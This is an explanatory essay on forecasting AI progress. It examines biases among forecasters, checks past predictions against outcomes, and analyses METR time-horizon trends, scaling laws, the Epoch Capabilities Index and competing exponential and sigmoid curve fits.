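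METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. Some programmers report enormous gains. After the first trial, we can't simply trust these reports, but we can't assume they are false either, because the programmers who make them are the most likely to be missing from the second trial.

### Who becomes a forecaster

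Selection can skew AI forecasts in the same way. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Impacts argues that optimists about AI are more likely to go into the field. Suppose everyone is equally well informed and their predicted dates for human-level AI are spread evenly between 2040 and 2080. If everyone with a date before 2060 becomes an AI researcher and nobody else does, the median researcher says 2050 while the median person says 2060. No researcher has been dishonest or changed their mind, and paying researchers for accuracy wouldn't move their median.

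The skew matters because researchers make most of the forecasts. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Of the 41 public predictions in its collection made since 2000, 29 came from these two groups.

AI Impacts estimates a gap of about two decades between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and those predicted by other AI researchers. The gap also appeared in Armstrong's recount. Expertise could explain some or all of it, so the gap is better treated as a rough upper limit on the bias than as an estimate of it.

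More recent data give less support to the idea that jobs determine forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and policy specialists among the panel's 339 experts, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. If working in the AI industry strongly distorted forecasts, the industry group's forecasts should have differed clearly from the others.

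The experts expected faster progress than the public. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030 and assist with 18% of US working hours, while the public's medians were 50% and 10%. In September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, Epoch AI declared that tier saturated. The experts had been asked about the easier tiers, but their mathematics forecast still looks much too low, and the public's was lower still.

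Groups that expect more good from AI also expect it sooner. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. It also asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years:

| Group | Median date | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
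| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Krizan and Windschitl describe the same kind of link among voters, and in both cases the cause is unclear. Hope could be producing the early dates, or knowing more about AI could be producing both the hope and the early dates. Three groups are also far too few to establish a pattern.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have the most obvious interest in predicting rapid progress, since doing so attracts investors, customers and staff. Murphy and colleagues report that these executives expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel did. The executives see unreleased models and internal results, so private knowledge could explain some of the gap. Checking their claims against outcomes is more informative than comparing them with other people's opinions.

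In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Jessica Taylor marks this false in *2025 in AI predictions*, her review of predictions whose deadlines had passed, although she doesn't think counting lines of code is a relevant test. Anthropic's own figures make the prediction look premature but not absurd. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. May was eight months after Amodei's deadline, and Anthropic probably uses AI more than most companies. But someone who had expected no change at Anthropic would by then have been much further off than Amodei.

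Elon Musk did worse. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, a prediction Taylor rates mostly false. In 2025 he predicted a superintelligence smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026. Anthropic has said it expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, so both predictions can soon be checked.

Some forecasts by company staff have held up better. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, an early version of Claude Mythos could complete tasks of 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. Whether the forecast was right depends on how reliable the work has to be.

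Most of the claims that Taylor checked were too optimistic about AI, whereas the scored forecasts mostly underestimated benchmark progress. These results may not conflict, because Taylor chose which claims to include, and she points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. The claims and forecasts were also about different things. Saying that AI will replace half of white-collar jobs in six months is much bolder than predicting a score on a mathematics test. The sceptics in her list had mixed results. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor's own prediction, that AI would still fail at a type of word puzzle, was wrong.

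The leaders in these cases may have exaggerated for gain, but they may also have been sincerely overconfident, or enthusiasts may be more likely to found AI companies. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing what leaders say in public with forecasts they make privately for money.

### Debates that changed few minds

In the 2022 tournament, debate mostly didn't bring participants' views on AI closer together. It should have if they disagreed only because they lacked information. Hope or fear may have stopped one side from listening, but the continued disagreement doesn't prove it.

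Three participants gave simpler explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said the written comment threads used for the debate didn't suit such complicated questions. Another said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn, which is closer to a motive. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

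The two groups also differed before they began. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The experts may have shared a bias, or people who had studied the danger may have joined a movement concerned about it.

The institute later organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this gap was predictable, since the organisers had chosen people with strong views, who had probably already heard the other side's best arguments.

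The size of the gap also makes convergence difficult. A probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% to odds of 1 to 4, which are about 208 times higher. Evidence that is twice as likely if the worried group is right should double a sceptic's odds, so a sceptic would need nearly eight independent pieces of such evidence to reach 20%. A debate can reveal arguments somebody has missed, but it produces few new facts about what AI will do.

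One of the sceptics wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group considered AI risk a serious and neglected problem, and found even a 0.1% to 1% risk frightening. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were close. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which wishful thinking doesn't explain very well.

### From motive to error

Good evidence that a forecaster is biased has different implications depending on whether we are relying on the forecaster's word, an argument or data.

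Bias matters a lot when we rely on someone's word, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the person would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose we give AGI within three years a 20% chance. A neutral expert would predict it 60% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that expert predict it triples our odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, and raises the probability to 43%. A company head who would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't raises our probability only to 22%. If the company head would predict it either way, we should stay at 20% and not go lower, because a claim that someone would have made anyway is no evidence that the claim is false.

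By the same reasoning, claims that go against the speaker's interests or known views deserve extra weight. Joel Becker defends straight-line extrapolation, but he led the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. METR then published evidence that its best-known finding was probably out of date. Either result could be wrong, but wishful thinking is unlikely to explain them.

An argument is different, because anyone can check its premises and whether the conclusion follows. C. S. Lewis called it "Bulverism" to explain why an opponent holds a mistaken belief without first showing that it is mistaken. If an investor argues that AI will improve because computing power is growing, the investor's shares have no bearing on whether it is growing or whether AI will improve as a result, but they are a reason to look for evidence the investor left out.

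Everyone in this debate could have a motive for bias. Company leaders profit from excitement, and some researchers have built careers on warning about AI. Critics of AI can build a reputation on being unimpressed, and a programmer may hope to keep her job. Pointing out bias helps readers choose between two forecasts only if they have reason to think one forecaster is more biased than the other and know roughly how much more. None of the studies estimates how much bias differs among hopeful, fearful and dismissive AI forecasters.

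The value of data depends on whether other people can repeat the measurement. Anthropic has put a number on the code written by Claude, but outsiders can't check it and have to rely on the company's word. METR published the data from both of its experiments with programmers, and an outside analyst used it to estimate how large a speed-up the missing tasks might have hidden.

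## Measured trends in AI and how past extrapolations held

Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends rely mainly on three measures: how well language models predict text, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Each has followed a fairly regular curve for several years. Enough time has passed to compare some extrapolations of these curves with later results.

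### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model assigned probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln(p), and researchers average this over a sample of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely words.

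In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power. Researchers often write the relationship with computing power as a power law with a floor:

loss = minimum loss + a × (computing power)^(−b)

The minimum is the loss that would remain however much computing power developers used. Researchers estimate a and b from small models. Kaplan and colleagues used no minimum and found b to be about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The law doesn't include time, so to predict next year's loss, a forecaster also has to predict how much computing power developers will buy.

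The law's form has held up better than the advice that Kaplan and colleagues drew from it. They recommended using most additional computing power to train larger models and relatively little to train on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same computing power but on less text.

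According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The prediction was very accurate, which is impressive for such a long extrapolation. But this is a single case that outsiders couldn't check, and companies have little reason to publish predictions that fail.

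### From loss to abilities

Most people want to know what an AI system will be able to do, which can't be read from its loss. OpenAI did predict how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The predictions were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Extrapolation would have failed on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible without being misled by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 did very well.

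Researchers argued for several years about whether such surprises were unavoidable. In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues described dozens of "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps resulted from how researchers scored the answers.

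Suppose that an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently, its chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per digit would improve gradually, while accuracy on whole answers would stay near zero and then rise sharply. This makes emergence less mysterious, but it only helps a forecaster who knows beforehand which gradual measure to follow. Whole-answer accuracy still matters to a person who needs correct sums.

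Later attempts to predict task performance often take two steps. For its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta first predicted, from computing power, how much probability the model would give to the right answers on a science exam, and then converted this into a score. The forecast extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power and was only slightly too low. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed many such relationships between loss and task performance and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Success on one exam is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another task.

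In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models, which gave outsiders a longer record to examine. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close together, although almost three years separated the models. Over much of that period, by METR's measure, the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete half the time grew from about 3.5 minutes of human work with GPT-4 to 214 minutes with GPT-5. A forecaster who judged progress by loss alone would have expected very little of this improvement, most of which came from further training after the model had learned to predict text and from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

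OpenAI's figures come from tests on a small amount of text, and losses aren't strictly comparable between models that divide words differently. Loss has started to fall again since GPT-5.3, so it may become a better guide to progress than it was between 2023 and 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability directly. It is based on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. The version METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks,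 METR had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Each AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the length of the task in human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable system has a higher α. The slope, β, determines how much the system's chance of success falls when a task takes people twice as long. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β, and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

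Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 give a rough estimate of the slope, β. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These are about 3.4 doublings apart. Over that range the left side of the equation falls from ln(4), or 1.39, to zero, so β is about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the model should succeed on about 40% of tasks lasting nearly ten hours.

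The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. At its time horizon, a system succeeds about half the time overall, but its odds vary from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

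### Checking the extrapolation

METR researchers introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. It also reported that the pace might have quickened in 2024, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) puts that possible faster pace at a doubling every four months.

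Anyone could have extended either pace at the time, so later systems provide a fair test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. A forecaster who used the seven-month trend would have predicted:

60 minutes × 2^(346 ÷ 207) = 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. These are the errors of three simple forecasts:

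| Forecast | Predicted time horizon | Actual value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 12 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| Doubling every four months | 7.1 hours | 1.7 |

Extrapolating the long-run trend correctly predicted rapid growth and was much more accurate than assuming no change. But the actual growth corresponds to a doubling every 97 days, more than twice as fast as the trend. The faster pace that METR had mentioned only as a possibility was the closest prediction, though it was also too slow.

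Both measurements are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 to 106 minutes. The seven-month trend would reach the bottom of the Opus 4.6 range only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true value was near the top of its range. METR also changed its statistical model between the two figures, when it corrected a mistake in March 2026. This lowered the values of recent systems by up to 20%, far too little to explain a nearly fourfold error.

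This is only one test of one series, and most of the growth took place within a single year. The result supports extending the trend over guessing that progress would stop, but it doesn't show that extending the trend is more accurate than asking a well-informed person, who might have given more weight to the faster pace of 2024.

### Why the starting date matters

A forecaster has to decide how much of the past to include when fitting a trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, with doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure is close to the one from Kwa and colleagues, so the long-run average had barely changed. The choice of starting date made a much larger difference:

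| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 12-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 290-fold |

If the pace really changed in 2024, including older systems makes the estimated pace too slow. But a short period contains few systems, so one or two unusually good ones can change the slope a lot. METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but no range for the doubling time since 2024. A forecaster who chooses the starting date after looking at the chart can, perhaps without noticing, pick one that gives the pace they already expected.

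Part of the faster pace came from a change in the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered one of its estimates for GPT-4 by 57%. Lower estimates for old systems and higher estimates for new ones make the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both figures covered mostly the same AI systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall.

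On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

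This allows a first rough test of the January doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out 210 days after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 207 days would give 24 hours, 131 days would give 36, and 89 days would give 62. A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle forecast was closest and the fastest one was too high. The starting value is too uncertain, and the new tasks too different, to settle which doubling time is right. But the result suggests that always preferring the steepest recent line is also a mistake.

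#### Other tasks

Trends measured on other tasks are also exponential, but their pace varies. METR found similar growth in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though from very different starting levels. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied METR's method to 50 problems from a mathematical programming website. In April 2026, the best systems had time horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours on these problems, and time horizons were doubling about every 75 days.

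Holmes and Schmitt measured each problem's difficulty by how long its five fastest human solvers took. These solvers are exceptional. An average strong solver would take longer, which would raise all the time horizons. If they took longer by the same factor on every problem, the doubling time wouldn't change. This is one reason growth rates are often more comparable between studies than time horizons in hours.

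### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks can cover only part of what AI systems do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The difficulty is that developers don't test every system on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI deals with this by estimating the ability of each system and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

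expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own k, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Two systems that share no benchmark can still be compared if other systems link them. For example, if A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared because B's results show how the two benchmarks relate.

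The method borrows from item-response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who sat different exams. METR's time horizon uses a similar approach, but as Nguyen and Fithian explain, METR ties ability to human working time, while Epoch AI doesn't tie it to anything outside the benchmarks. This allows the index to include very different tests but makes its units harder to interpret. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so points are meaningful only for comparing models.

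The best score on the index began to rise faster in 2024, then kept about the same pace for two years. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

A forecaster who added 15 points a year to GPT-5's August 2025 score of 150 would have predicted 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The same line gives about 169 for early November, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then, above the pre-Astra trend. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at 15 points a year. A single record could reflect an unusually good system or the start of a faster trend, and the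 next few releases should help show which.

The index and the time horizon show similar trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam notes that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, though he doubts that we can learn much about real work from either measure. At that rate, fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two series measure many of the same systems on similar tasks.

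#### Public and unreleased systems

A forecaster's answer to whether progress has accelerated again since late 2025 depends on which systems they can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on results from unreleased models, found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the pace on the company's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

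In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be explained by progress at the old pace plus one jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models made that explanation hard to believe. A forecaster who extends the public record may therefore be starting from data that is several months out of date.

The starting date also matters here. METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the best AI in the field, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't imply that the best available AI is improving twice as fast.

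### How a series ends

Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release. On a saturated benchmark, the best systems all score near the maximum, so two systems that both score 98% could differ greatly in capability. Scores then level off because of the test's limit, and a forecaster unaware of this could mistake the plateau for a slowdown in AI.

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can't estimate it well without tasks that the systems sometimes fail. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Its estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

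Only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If an AI system solved four of the five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so its time horizon could be well below 16 hours or far above it. Running the system more often on the same tasks helps little, so METR needs more long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt.

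Long tasks take many hours of skilled work to produce. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and some will fail. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that were at least eight hours long, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The upper part of the trend therefore depends partly on people's judgement of how long the work would take, even though nobody has to judge whether the AI succeeded.

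Kinniment and colleagues extended the series with longer tasks and also included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential growth continued on tasks with checkable answers, but AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Replacing the tasks keeps a series going but makes its early and late results harder to compare. Ideally METR would test every old system on the new tasks, but for Time Horizon 1.1 it re-estimated only 14 of 33 systems, partly because some were no longer available and others needed different software to run. It had to keep the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the seven-month doubling trend since 2019 combines results from two sets of tasks.

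## How the same data support different curves

Extending a trend requires choosing a curve as well as a starting date. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons, but in February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a sigmoid fits the same data at least as well. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential, passes an inflection point and then levels off. The researchers fitted one to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so on their account the slowdown had already begun.

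METR's curve is a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons:

ln(time horizon) = β₀ + β₁ × release date

Ge and colleagues fitted this instead:

time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here γ is the ceiling, and the curve reaches half of it at the inflection point. The other two numbers determine how steeply the curve rises and when.

METR's researchers had also tried a sigmoid in 2025, and their inflection point was far in the future. Such different answers are possible because a sigmoid well below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. METR gives this as a reason not to use one: if the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them can produce wildly different ceilings. This table compares an exponential with two sigmoids that start out the same:

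| No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 hours | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 hours | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 hours | 500 | 91 |

When the exponential reaches ten hours, the lower sigmoid is only 9% below it. METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two, so no one could tell from them which of the three curves was right. A ceiling is easier to estimate once the inflection point has passed, and Ge and colleagues believed it had. But only three of their 15 models came out after June 2025.

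### Two abilities that multiply

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, an AI system's time horizon depends on the product of its base ability and its ability to reason:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid over time. The reasoning term applies only to systems trained to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Suppose base ability levels off at a time horizon of 10 minutes, and reasoning then multiplies it by 2, 4 and 8. The time horizon keeps doubling, to 20, 40 and 80 minutes, so a chart shows unbroken exponential growth even though base ability has stopped growing.

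When Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data, they estimated that the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. On this view, exponential growth will continue only if developers find another method as important as reasoning. Ge and colleagues left it to experts in the field to judge whether that will happen.

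This is a better argument than the fit of either curve. If progress depends on a few large discoveries, Popper's objection still applies. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they could have divided progress into many more parts, such as better data, training methods and designs. With more parts, the trend depends less on any one of them.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues squared each curve's error in minutes for each model and took the average:

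| Curve | Average squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The sigmoid seems to win easily, but that depends on measuring errors in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which amounts to measuring errors in doublings. The two scales can rank the same pair of errors in opposite orders:

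| Predicted | Actual | Error in minutes | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| 200 minutes | 240 minutes | 40 | 0.26 |

When the errors are squared, the second counts 100 times as much as the first if they are measured in minutes, but the first counts about 14 times as much as the second if they are measured in doublings. A curve fitted in minutes can therefore be badly wrong about early systems while adding little to its total squared error. GPT-3.5, for example, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. A curve that put it at four minutes would be off by three doublings, but the squared error in minutes would be only about 12, less than half the sigmoid's average.

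Measuring in minutes gives the most weight to recent systems, which are the most relevant to the near future. But measuring in doublings suits this data better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. If a measurement of four hours could easily be off by two hours, a curve that misses it by 40 minutes isn't clearly wrong.

The last row of the first table shows that the comparison can tell us little. The model with two exponentials includes a single exponential as a special case, since setting γ₂ to zero removes reasoning. If Ge and colleagues had fitted this model to minimise errors in minutes, it couldn't have done worse than METR's curve, yet its average squared error is more than eight times as large. This is because they fitted the two-part models to AI systems' successes and failures on individual tasks, but fitted the single sigmoid by minimising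 the same errors they then used to compare the curves.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also note that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's (three for the single sigmoid, two for the exponential). Extra numbers can improve a fit while making forecasts worse, as happened with the formula that combined Moore's law and Wright's law.

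They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They repeat this aim in the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, but give it a much bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the next models compared with the plateau

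By a rough calculation, the sigmoid's ceiling can't have been much above five hours. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point and had a time horizon of 137 minutes on the tasks METR was then using. The curve must have been lower than this at the inflection point, or only slightly higher if it fitted GPT-5 poorly, and the ceiling is twice that height. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped just before that model.

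The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". But METR didn't publish the new models' scores until 20 February, about two weeks after their release. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For these scores, METR used the new set of tasks that had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about eight hours, which is within the range for Claude Opus 4.6.

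Later AI models made the ceiling much harder to defend. Even the bottom of METR's range for the early version of Claude Mythos, 8.5 hours, was slightly above it, and the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra was far above it. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update showed continued growth. This also counts against the plateau the second model predicted after July 2026, though METR had changed its tasks again and only four months had passed.

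In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the preprint first in a list of mistaken predictions of plateaus, ahead of the projections of solar power and birth rates. He accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but objects to assuming that it will end at about the time somebody analyses it. He asks people who predict a plateau what will cause it and whether they have accounted for data centre growth and better algorithms. If they treat AI as a black box instead, he asks why they don't start from a default such as Lindy's law, under which a trend should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

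The new scores refute the prediction of a plateau at this date, but a plateau could still come later, and developers may need new methods to postpone it. The scores also partly support Ge and colleagues' point about fragility, since METR's seven-month exponential was also wrong, though in the opposite direction from the one they had warned about.

### Four curves that agree about the past

Other curves also fit METR's data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four possible paths for AI ability, using data on systems up to GPT-5.2. One path gives steady exponential growth in time horizons, two give growth that speeds up, and the fourth levels off. All four were equally accurate at predicting whether systems would succeed at tasks, with a Brier score of 0.067. The first three eventually reach any time horizon, while the fourth almost never reaches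 a month.

METR's Thomas Kwa objected that data from before 2023 would probably rule out some of these curves. Moss added the older systems and again found little difference between the four, although every smooth curve fit a visible bend in the data somewhat poorly. Moss also compared how well each curve predicted individual results left out of the fit, and the scores were close. This test mostly checks whether a curve can fill gaps in the record, so a curve that scores well may still be wrong about results after the last measurement.

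The data can still provide evidence against some curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also tested curves on data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of progress since 2023. On three of them, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two straight lines with different slopes did best. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models caused the change of pace. Ge and colleagues also attribute continued progress to reasoning, but this explanation doesn't show how long reasoning will keep improving.

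### How much the time horizons depend on METR's method

These comparisons treat each time horizon as a measurement, but it is a point on a fitted curve. In January, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate how precise time horizons are. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined how much time horizons change under other reasonable methods. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because that model's results depended most on the choice of method.

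METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Because the curve treats these failures as very unlikely, they have a large effect on the fit and make the curve flatter. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the time horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. Its time horizon at 80% success almost doubled, to over two hours.

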